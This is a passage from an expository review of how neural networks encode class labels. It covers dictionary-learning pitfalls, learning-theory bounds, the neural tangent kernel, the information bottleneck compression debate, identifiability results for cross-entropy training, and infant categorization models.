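A label may be split over many features, in which case no single candidate will match the linear probe and removing one will change little. A split could arise if a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features, y, to the current token's features, x, giving x + Ay. Wattenberg and Viégas conjecture that the dictionary could then contain two directions, v and Av, for every original feature. "Yes" could have one feature for the current word and another for the previous one, with different effects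 on the output. One can test for splitting by training a probe on the best one, two, four and eight features and seeing how many it needs to match the probe on the full activations.

Another common error is a feature that fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. A dictionary may contain a "dog" feature that is inactive on whippets because a separate whippet feature already includes the dog direction. Researchers call this absorption. The images that activate "dog" most strongly would not reveal it, so one has to check the dog images on which the feature is inactive.

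An autoencoder may also have no feature for the label. In some models, Drechsel and Herbold found no autoencoder feature that separated positive from negative emotion, although methods aimed at emotion could still detect the difference to some extent. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, so they may leave out a rare property that accounts for little variance, even if that property determines the answer.

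A probe that finds the label in the residual, x − x̂, doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks it. In preliminary work described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons. A classifier that used only the residual did about as well as those that used the features or the full activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of active features. If a feature's true strength is 5 and the autoencoder estimates it as 4.5, 0.5 remains in the residual along the same direction, where a probe can read it. Before concluding that a label is missing, one should therefore remove from the residual the directions of all the features that predict it, then train the probe again.

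The feature that best separates the classes may also represent something that only correlates with the label. Bricken and colleagues found that one of their classifiers relied on a feature for academic formatting instructions, which were more common in their harmless training prompts. They noticed the problem because they could read the texts that activated the feature. A plain linear probe could have used the same shortcut without making it visible.

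The number of label features depends partly on the dictionary. When He and colleagues retrained their readout autoencoder from different starting weights, the words associated with one feature were sometimes split among several new ones. A larger dictionary may also split a "dog" feature into separate features for breeds. Before concluding that a network has one dog feature or twelve, a researcher should train dictionaries of at least two sizes, each from several sets of starting weights, and count the features in each.

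## What theories of learning predict, and where they stop applying

All the tests so far start from a network that is already trained. With a good enough theory of learning, we could predict before training how a network will encode the output label "dog". But researchers developed most existing theories to explain why networks do well on new data, so these theories apply only indirectly to how networks encode labels.

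### Error bounds

Statistical learning theory treats the label as the value of an unknown function of the picture. Training selects one function from a set of candidates, and the theory limits how much worse that function can do on new pictures than on the training pictures. A survey, *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), describes many of its tools as inequalities of this kind for models with limited capacity. In one of the simplest, there are M candidates and n training pictures, and with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

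|test error − training error| ≤ √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

This formula doesn't include activations. Stretching or skewing the last hidden activations doesn't change the network's answers, or its error, if the readout weights compensate. This holds even if the change makes the "dog" direction a hundred times longer or spreads it over every neuron in the layer. Two networks can also compute the same answers, and so have the same error, using quite different features. A theorem that concerns only the error therefore can't show whether a network represents "dog" the way it represents fur.

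Some bounds replace M with a measure of the size of the weights, and rescaling the layer in this way does change those bounds. They still don't depend on what the layer encodes, because two networks with very different features can have weights of the same size.

The simple bound is also far too loose for deep networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and if each takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 352 million candidates. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the formula limits the difference between training and test error to about 50, although it can't exceed 1. A bound that uses only the number of candidates can't be much better, because the same networks can memorize random labels, with zero training error and test error at chance.

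### Fixed features

The kernel view does describe what happens inside the network, but it assumes that training barely changes the features there. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for picture x, with all its weights collected in θ, and let θ₀ be the random starting weights. As long as the weights move only a little,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)·(θ − θ₀), where φ(x) = ∂f/∂θ at θ₀.

The vector φ(x) has one entry for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the output for picture x. The starting weights determine φ before the network is trained on any labels, so training only chooses the coefficients θ − θ₀. The similarity φ(x)·φ(x′) between two pictures is called the neural tangent kernel. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this approach focuses on infinitely wide networks. In a very wide network, each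 weight needs to move so little that the approximation can become accurate.

On this view, "dog" is a weighted sum of features the network had before training. A network trained from the same random weights to distinguish grass from carpet would keep the same features and only weight them differently.

The change in the hidden layer can be tiny. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units with activations of about 1 and readout weights of about 0.01, and training has to raise the "dog" logit by 1. Shifting each activation by 0.01 in the direction its readout weight favors is enough, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This adds about 0.01% to the layer's squared activity. Random features may already separate dogs from cats to some extent, but training on the label would hardly increase the share of the layer's variance that the label accounts for.

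Training often changes the features of real classifiers substantially. In the networks of Papyan and colleagues, the label came to dominate the last hidden layer, and Grigg and colleagues found that the last layers of networks trained with labels diverged from those of networks trained without them. When features change this much, the trained network's φ differs from the φ of the starting weights, so the kernel view doesn't apply.

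To check whether a theory that assumes fixed features applies to a given network, one can compute the kernel for a few hundred images before and after training and compare the two tables of similarities. Training only a readout on the untrained network is a check that takes less compute. Alain and Bengio's probe classified handwritten digits well from random layers, so a fixed-feature theory may be roughly right for that task.

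### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed around 2000, is the theory that comes closest to claiming that only the label should survive. It uses mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X and H(X|Y) is the number still needed once Y is known. For a picture X, a label Y and a layer's activations T, the best layer is the one that minimizes

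I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term penalizes everything the layer retains about the picture, the second rewards what it retains about the label, and β sets the exchange rate. Suppose dogs on grass, dogs on carpet, cats on grass and cats on carpet are equally common. A layer could then retain the following:

| What the layer retains | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Value to minimize, with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
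| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For any β above 1, the best layer retains the animal and drops the background. If the label is uncertain for some pictures, the layer should also retain the probability of "dog", which also helps predict the label. It should retain information about fur only to the extent that fur affects this probability.

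Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, point out that reversibly transforming a layer doesn't change how much information it carries about the input or the label. They therefore treat the original and transformed layers as equivalent "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input". So the theory can predict whether a layer retains information about fur as well as the label "dog", but not whether it represents the two in the same way. The theory also can't predict the depth at which the label becomes readable, because information about the label can't increase from one layer to the next, while the accuracy of linear probes usually does.

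### Does training compress the input?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training finds nearly optimal layers even though its loss has no term for compression. They trained small fully connected networks with the tanh activation function, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The inputs were all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary values, so identifying one takes 12 bits. The yes/no label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so an ideal layer would need to keep at most 6 bits.

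To measure the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each activation fell into, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each input and label. They repeated this with 50 random starting points.

The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. The second phase began once the training error was small and the random fluctuations in the weight updates were larger than the average update. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the resulting random drift in the weights causes this loss of information, called compression, and that compression is largely why the networks don't overfit.

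Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested whether training has two phases, whether compression causes good performance on new data, and whether randomness in training causes compression. They concluded that none of the three claims holds in general. According to a 2020 review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, when Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers no longer compressed on either the original task or MNIST.

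A small example shows how tanh can produce the effect. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on which of three equally likely inputs the network is given. Its activations are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into three of the 30 bins. If training makes the weights four times larger, the neuron receives 2, 4 or 8 instead, and all three activations are above 0.96 and fall into the top bin. The measured information drops from 1.58 bits to zero, although the neuron still gives a different activation for each input. ReLU has no upper limit, so its activations for large positive inputs aren't squeezed together in this way.

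Compression didn't reliably go with good performance on new data either. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the patterns compressed its layers but did poorly on the rest. Two other networks had the same information curves, without any compression, but performed very differently on new data. To test the role of randomness, Saxe and colleagues used all the training examples for every weight update, which removes the sampling noise, and the tanh networks still compressed.

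Measuring compression in an ordinary network has a more basic problem, because the network always gives the same activations for the same input. If the 4,096 patterns all produce different activations, the layer contains all 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. With continuous inputs, the information is generally infinite. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) therefore attributes the compression seen in tanh networks to randomness that the analysis added.

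The dispute became heated during the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote a response claiming that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by studying quantized networks, whose activations take only a limited set of values, so the information can be calculated exactly. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, they found consistent compression only in the output layer, and a separate review by Geiger concluded that the absence of compression is more likely to be the rule.

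Other experiments disagree about when compression happens. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found none in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. Compression is also hard to measure in the large networks used in practice. The estimator for convolutional networks in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, didn't scale to the widths of VGG and ResNet. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that Schwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote, calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the dispute as unresolved and adds that the causal link between compression and generalization is unclear.

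A weaker form of the claim, that hidden layers compress the part of the input that is irrelevant to the task, has better support and matters more for comparing "dog" with fur or grass. In the 2019 version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs that were partly relevant to the task and partly irrelevant. The hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. The compression happened while the networks were fitting the labels, not in a later phase. This result fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training partly suppresses irrelevant features.

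Adding a penalty to the loss can also make a network compress. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for networks that first predict concepts a person can name, then use those concepts to predict the label. If a network trained this way retains little besides the label, the penalty may be the reason, so the result isn't evidence about how labels affect a network in ordinary training.

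### Counting the bits behind a merged label

Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five labels, which provides a test that doesn't require estimating I(X;T). The calculation below uses their result but isn't theirs.

Five equally common labels carry log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and ten equally common classes carry log₂ 10 = 3.32. If the last hidden layer retained only the merged label, it could contain at most 2.32 bits about the original class. But Yang and colleagues could recover that class from the layer with 93% accuracy. Fano's inequality converts an error rate e into a limit on the remaining uncertainty about the class, C:

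H(C|T) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂ 9.

The 9 is the number of wrong classes. With e = 0.07, the first two terms add up to 0.37 and the last is 0.22, so at most 0.59 bits of uncertainty remain. The layer must therefore contain at least 3.32 − 0.59 = 2.73 bits about the original class, which is 0.41 more than the label could provide.

This limit is cautious because it allows for errors spread over all nine wrong classes. The merged label M gives a tighter one. Someone who knows that a picture is labeled "airplane or dog" needs one more bit to know which it is. If they use the probe to choose between the two, they'll be wrong at most 7% of the time, which leaves at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty. The layer therefore provides at least 0.63 bits of information about which it is.

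In a repeat of the experiment, accuracy alone would be a more sensitive test than Fano's inequality. Any accuracy clearly above 50% is enough, whereas the first calculation with Fano's inequality exceeds 2.32 bits only when accuracy is above about 87%. Measuring in bits, however, allows comparisons between networks with different numbers of labels.

Like a probe's accuracy, the information in an exact, noise-free layer doesn't depend on scale, so this result is compatible with neural collapse. Scale does matter when there is noise. Suppose airplanes and dogs lie at +1 and −1 along some direction, and each activation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The layer then contains almost all of the one bit needed to tell them apart. If training moves the two positions to +0.01 and −0.01 and the noise stays the same, only about 0.007 bits remain. The five labels are much farther apart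 and would still be distinct. A claim that a layer has compressed its input therefore needs to include the noise level, because the same layer may have discarded or retained the difference between airplanes and dogs depending on how much noise one assumes.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

According to another theory, training on labels can reveal everything else. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a classifier can recover all the variables that generated its data, up to a linear transformation. A picture's underlying variables (for example, how furry the animal is and how long its ears are) form a vector z of length 1. Each class c has a typical vector v_c, and pictures of that class cluster around it with probability

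p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z),

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A function g turns z into the picture, and different vectors never give the same picture.

The proof can be sketched with the softmax formula. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class c over class c′ for a given picture are κ(v_c − v_c′)·z. A network that minimizes the loss perfectly has to output these log-odds, so

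β(w_c − w_c′)·h = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z

for every pair of classes, where β is a scale that the network learns (unrelated to the β of the information bottleneck). The right side is linear in z, and with enough classes pointing in different directions, the equations determine h completely. The last hidden layer is then a linear transformation of z, so fur and ear length both have directions there. "Dog" has one too, since its readout weights correspond to the typical dog in the same space. If the assumptions hold, the label is therefore an ordinary direction among the other features.

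The number of classes has to exceed the number of variables, so a cat-or-dog classifier can recover only one variable. The theorem also assumes that the hidden layer has exactly one dimension per variable. In a wider layer, the equations determine only the part of h that affects the logits, and the other directions could encode anything.

A related theorem in the same paper predicts that a network can learn to represent "dog" without having it as a label. The theorem covers DIET, a method that gives every training picture its own label and trains the network to recognize altered copies of that picture. At the optimum, all pictures of the same class have the same readout weights, even though the labels don't indicate which pictures share a class. But the proof assumes that altered copies of one terrier picture vary as much as pictures of dogs in general, which cropping and recoloring can't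 achieve. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic.

The information bottleneck predicts that the layer discards almost everything, while this theorem predicts that it retains everything. The predictions differ mainly because the two assume different relationships between labels and data. Under the bottleneck, the layer retains whatever affects the label probabilities. If there are many classes and they overlap, the exact probabilities reveal all of z, so a layer that retains them perfectly has nothing left to discard, and the two predictions agree. If every dog is certain to be labeled "dog", all dogs have the same label probabilities, so the differences between them are irrelevant.

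Late training also violates the assumptions of the theorem. A network trained long after it reaches zero training error keeps pushing its predicted label probabilities towards 0 and 1 instead of the true values. Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse under these conditions.

Simulations by Reizinger and colleagues suggest that the result is sensitive to the number of variables, the tightness of the clusters, and the shape of the distribution. They trained networks on 1,000 artificial examples and measured how well a linear map from the hidden layer predicted the true variables. With five variables, 100 classes and κ = 10, the map explained 99.8% of the variance. The share fell to 82.1% with 20 variables, and to 65.5% with five variables but tighter clusters (κ = 50). Tight clusters probably lower the share because they make the labels almost certain. For an example at the center of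 its cluster, the log-odds against a class whose typical vector is perpendicular rise from 10 to 50, and the loss barely changes between such extreme values. Replacing the assumed distribution with a normal one made little difference, but a Laplace distribution reduced the share to 85.4%.

They also trained image networks to name the object in computer-generated and photographed scenes. In a dataset called Shapes 3D, linear predictions of an object's size from the pixels had a correlation of 0.21 with its true size. The correlation was 0.99 when the predictions used the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on the object's shape. For an object's horizontal position in photographs, using activations instead of pixels raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.83.

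These results show that size and position are readable in networks that never had to output them, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Another of the datasets, dSprites, has only three shapes, and an object's shape is independent of its position. The probabilities of the three labels therefore contain no information about position, yet position was readable with a correlation of 0.99. The architecture may be responsible, since position also became more readable with depth in the object classifier that neuroscientists compared with macaques. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, but Reizinger and colleagues report only raw pixels as a baseline for these datasets.

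Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks in their test on ImageNet photographs. People had marked each photograph for properties such as unusual color, pose or brightness. Linear probes on two trained classifiers detected most of these properties better than chance, but probes could also detect brightness and darkness in the untrained networks and even in the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues note that these properties are probably not the true variables behind the photographs, and that an object's pose doesn't fit the geometry their theory assumes because rotations form a differently shaped space. Above-chance probe accuracy is also much weaker evidence than the nearly perfect linear map in the simulations.

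### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have debated directly whether a category's name is just another of its features. In his rational model of categorization (1991), John Anderson treated it as one. His model groups objects into clusters and predicts any unknown property j from the observed properties F:

P(j|F) = Σₖ P(cluster k|F) P(j|cluster k).

The same sum gives the probability that a barking animal has fur and the probability that people call it a dog, with no separate rule for the name.

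In the late 1990s, Yamauchi and Markman tested whether people treat a category's name as just another feature. In the classification task, learners saw an object's features and supplied its name. In the inference task, they saw the name and all but one of the features and supplied the missing feature. If a name is just a feature, both tasks amount to filling in a gap in the same list. But classification learners tended to focus on the features that distinguish the categories, while inference learners learned more about what typical members are like. The difference resembles the one between training a network to output labels and training it to predict missing parts of its input.

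Names seem to have a special role for adults. *Effects of Labelling on Object Perception and Categorisation in Infants* (Capelier-Mourguy, 2019) cites work by Yamauchi and colleagues in which people treated category names such as "dog" differently from names of features such as "snout". Names may not have this role for young children. In one experiment, Deng and Sloutsky taught four- and five-year-olds two named categories of stick figures whose moving heads were as reliable a clue to the category as the names. They then presented figures with the name of one category and the head of the other, and asked for a missing feature. The children chose the feature that went with the head, while most adults chose the one that went with the name.

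On the opposing view, names help even infants form categories by drawing their attention to what the members share. Waxman and Markow found in 1995 that infants of 12 to 13 months could form narrow categories such as cows without a name, but needed a name to form broad ones such as animals. Some later evidence for this view was weaker than it looked. Two studies reported that infants grouped dinosaurs together when they heard a name but not when they heard tones. In 2012, Chen and Westermann added a silent condition and found that infants formed the same category. So the tones had probably interfered with learning, and the name may not have helped. In a probing study, an untrained network serves the same purpose as the silent condition.

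### Models of infants learning names

Two groups built neural networks to test whether treating a name as a feature could explain infants' behavior. Gliozzi et al. (2009), in *Labels as Features (Not Names) for Infant Categorization*, used self-organizing maps, which arrange similar inputs near each other without being given correct answers. They included the name in the input, and the network processed it like any visual feature. They ran 24 networks per experiment, to match a group of infants, and presented each object only once.

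The networks reproduced results from experiments by Plunkett, Hu and Cohen, in which ten-month-olds who heard a single name formed one category from objects they would otherwise have divided into two. Gliozzi et al. concluded that names need not act as invitations to form categories early in life, because they could have the same effect if infants processed them like the objects' other features.

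*Neurocomputational models capture the effect of learned labels* (Capelier-Mourguy, Twomey and Westermann, 2020) compared two versions of the idea by modeling an experiment with ten-month-olds. Parents and infants played with two toys for three minutes a day for a week, and the parents named only one of the toys. When the infants later saw pictures of both toys in silence, they looked longer at the one whose name they had learned.

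Both models used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a smaller hidden layer. Each had a slow-learning autoencoder for long-term memory and a fast-learning one for short-term memory. Ten units encoded how a toy looks, eight how it feels and five its name. In the labels-as-features model, the name was both an input and an output, like every other property. In the rival model, the name appeared only among the outputs of the long-term memory, so the network learned to produce it from how the toy looked and felt.

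They simulated 40 infants with each model. After training the models on both toys, they switched off the name and touch inputs, left the name outputs out of the error, and used the short-term network's reconstruction error as a stand-in for looking time. In the labels-as-features model, the error was clearly larger for the toy that had a name during training, although the gap narrowed over the eight trials. In the rival model, the error did not differ overall between the toys.

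This result depends somewhat on the details of the model. *A neurocomputational model of the effect of learned labels* (2016) used an earlier version with a single autoencoder, in which the output-only model also showed a small effect of the name. The effect was larger in the labels-as-features model but still accounted for well under 1% of the variation.

Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues extended their 2020 labels-as-features model to categories with several members, again naming only one category. In the long-term memory's hidden layer, members of the unnamed category started out about 11% farther apart than members of the named one, and the gap narrowed during training. So a shared name brings members closer together even when it's an ordinary feature. The last layer of a classifier does this much more strongly, but clustering by label isn't enough to show that the label has a special status.

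### Where the comparison with infants fails

In the model that fit the infants' behavior, the name is one of the inputs. The hidden layer learns to use it when reconstructing the toy, including its appearance. When the name is missing, the hidden activations shift and the model reconstructs the toy's appearance less accurately. This larger error produces the longer looking time.

A cat-or-dog classifier never receives "dog" as an input, so no input is missing when it classifies a new picture. It most resembles the rival model, which only outputs the name and didn't reproduce the infants' behavior. The infant studies therefore can't support the claim that an image classifier represents its label as one feature among many. They don't count against it either, because the models use reconstruction error as a stand-in for looking time, and a classifier doesn't reconstruct its input.

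Capelier-Mourguy and colleagues suggest that a labels-as-features network might rely less on the name as an input as it gains experience, until it effectively becomes the output-only model. An earlier output-only model by Westermann and Mareschal, with 208 objects in 26 categories, also represented members of a named category as more similar to each other. But it predicted shorter looking times for new members of a named category, the opposite of the labels-as-features prediction.

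A language model is more like the network that fit the infants' results, since "dog" appears both in its input and in the text it is trained to predict. A researcher could give it a version of the infants' test by fine-tuning it on descriptions of two invented objects, only one of which has a name, and then presenting both descriptions without names. If the model predicted the remaining words less well for the object that used to have a name, it would have learned the name as part of its representation of the object. Training a second copy of the model with the name on the other object would rule out the possibility that one description is simply harder to predict.
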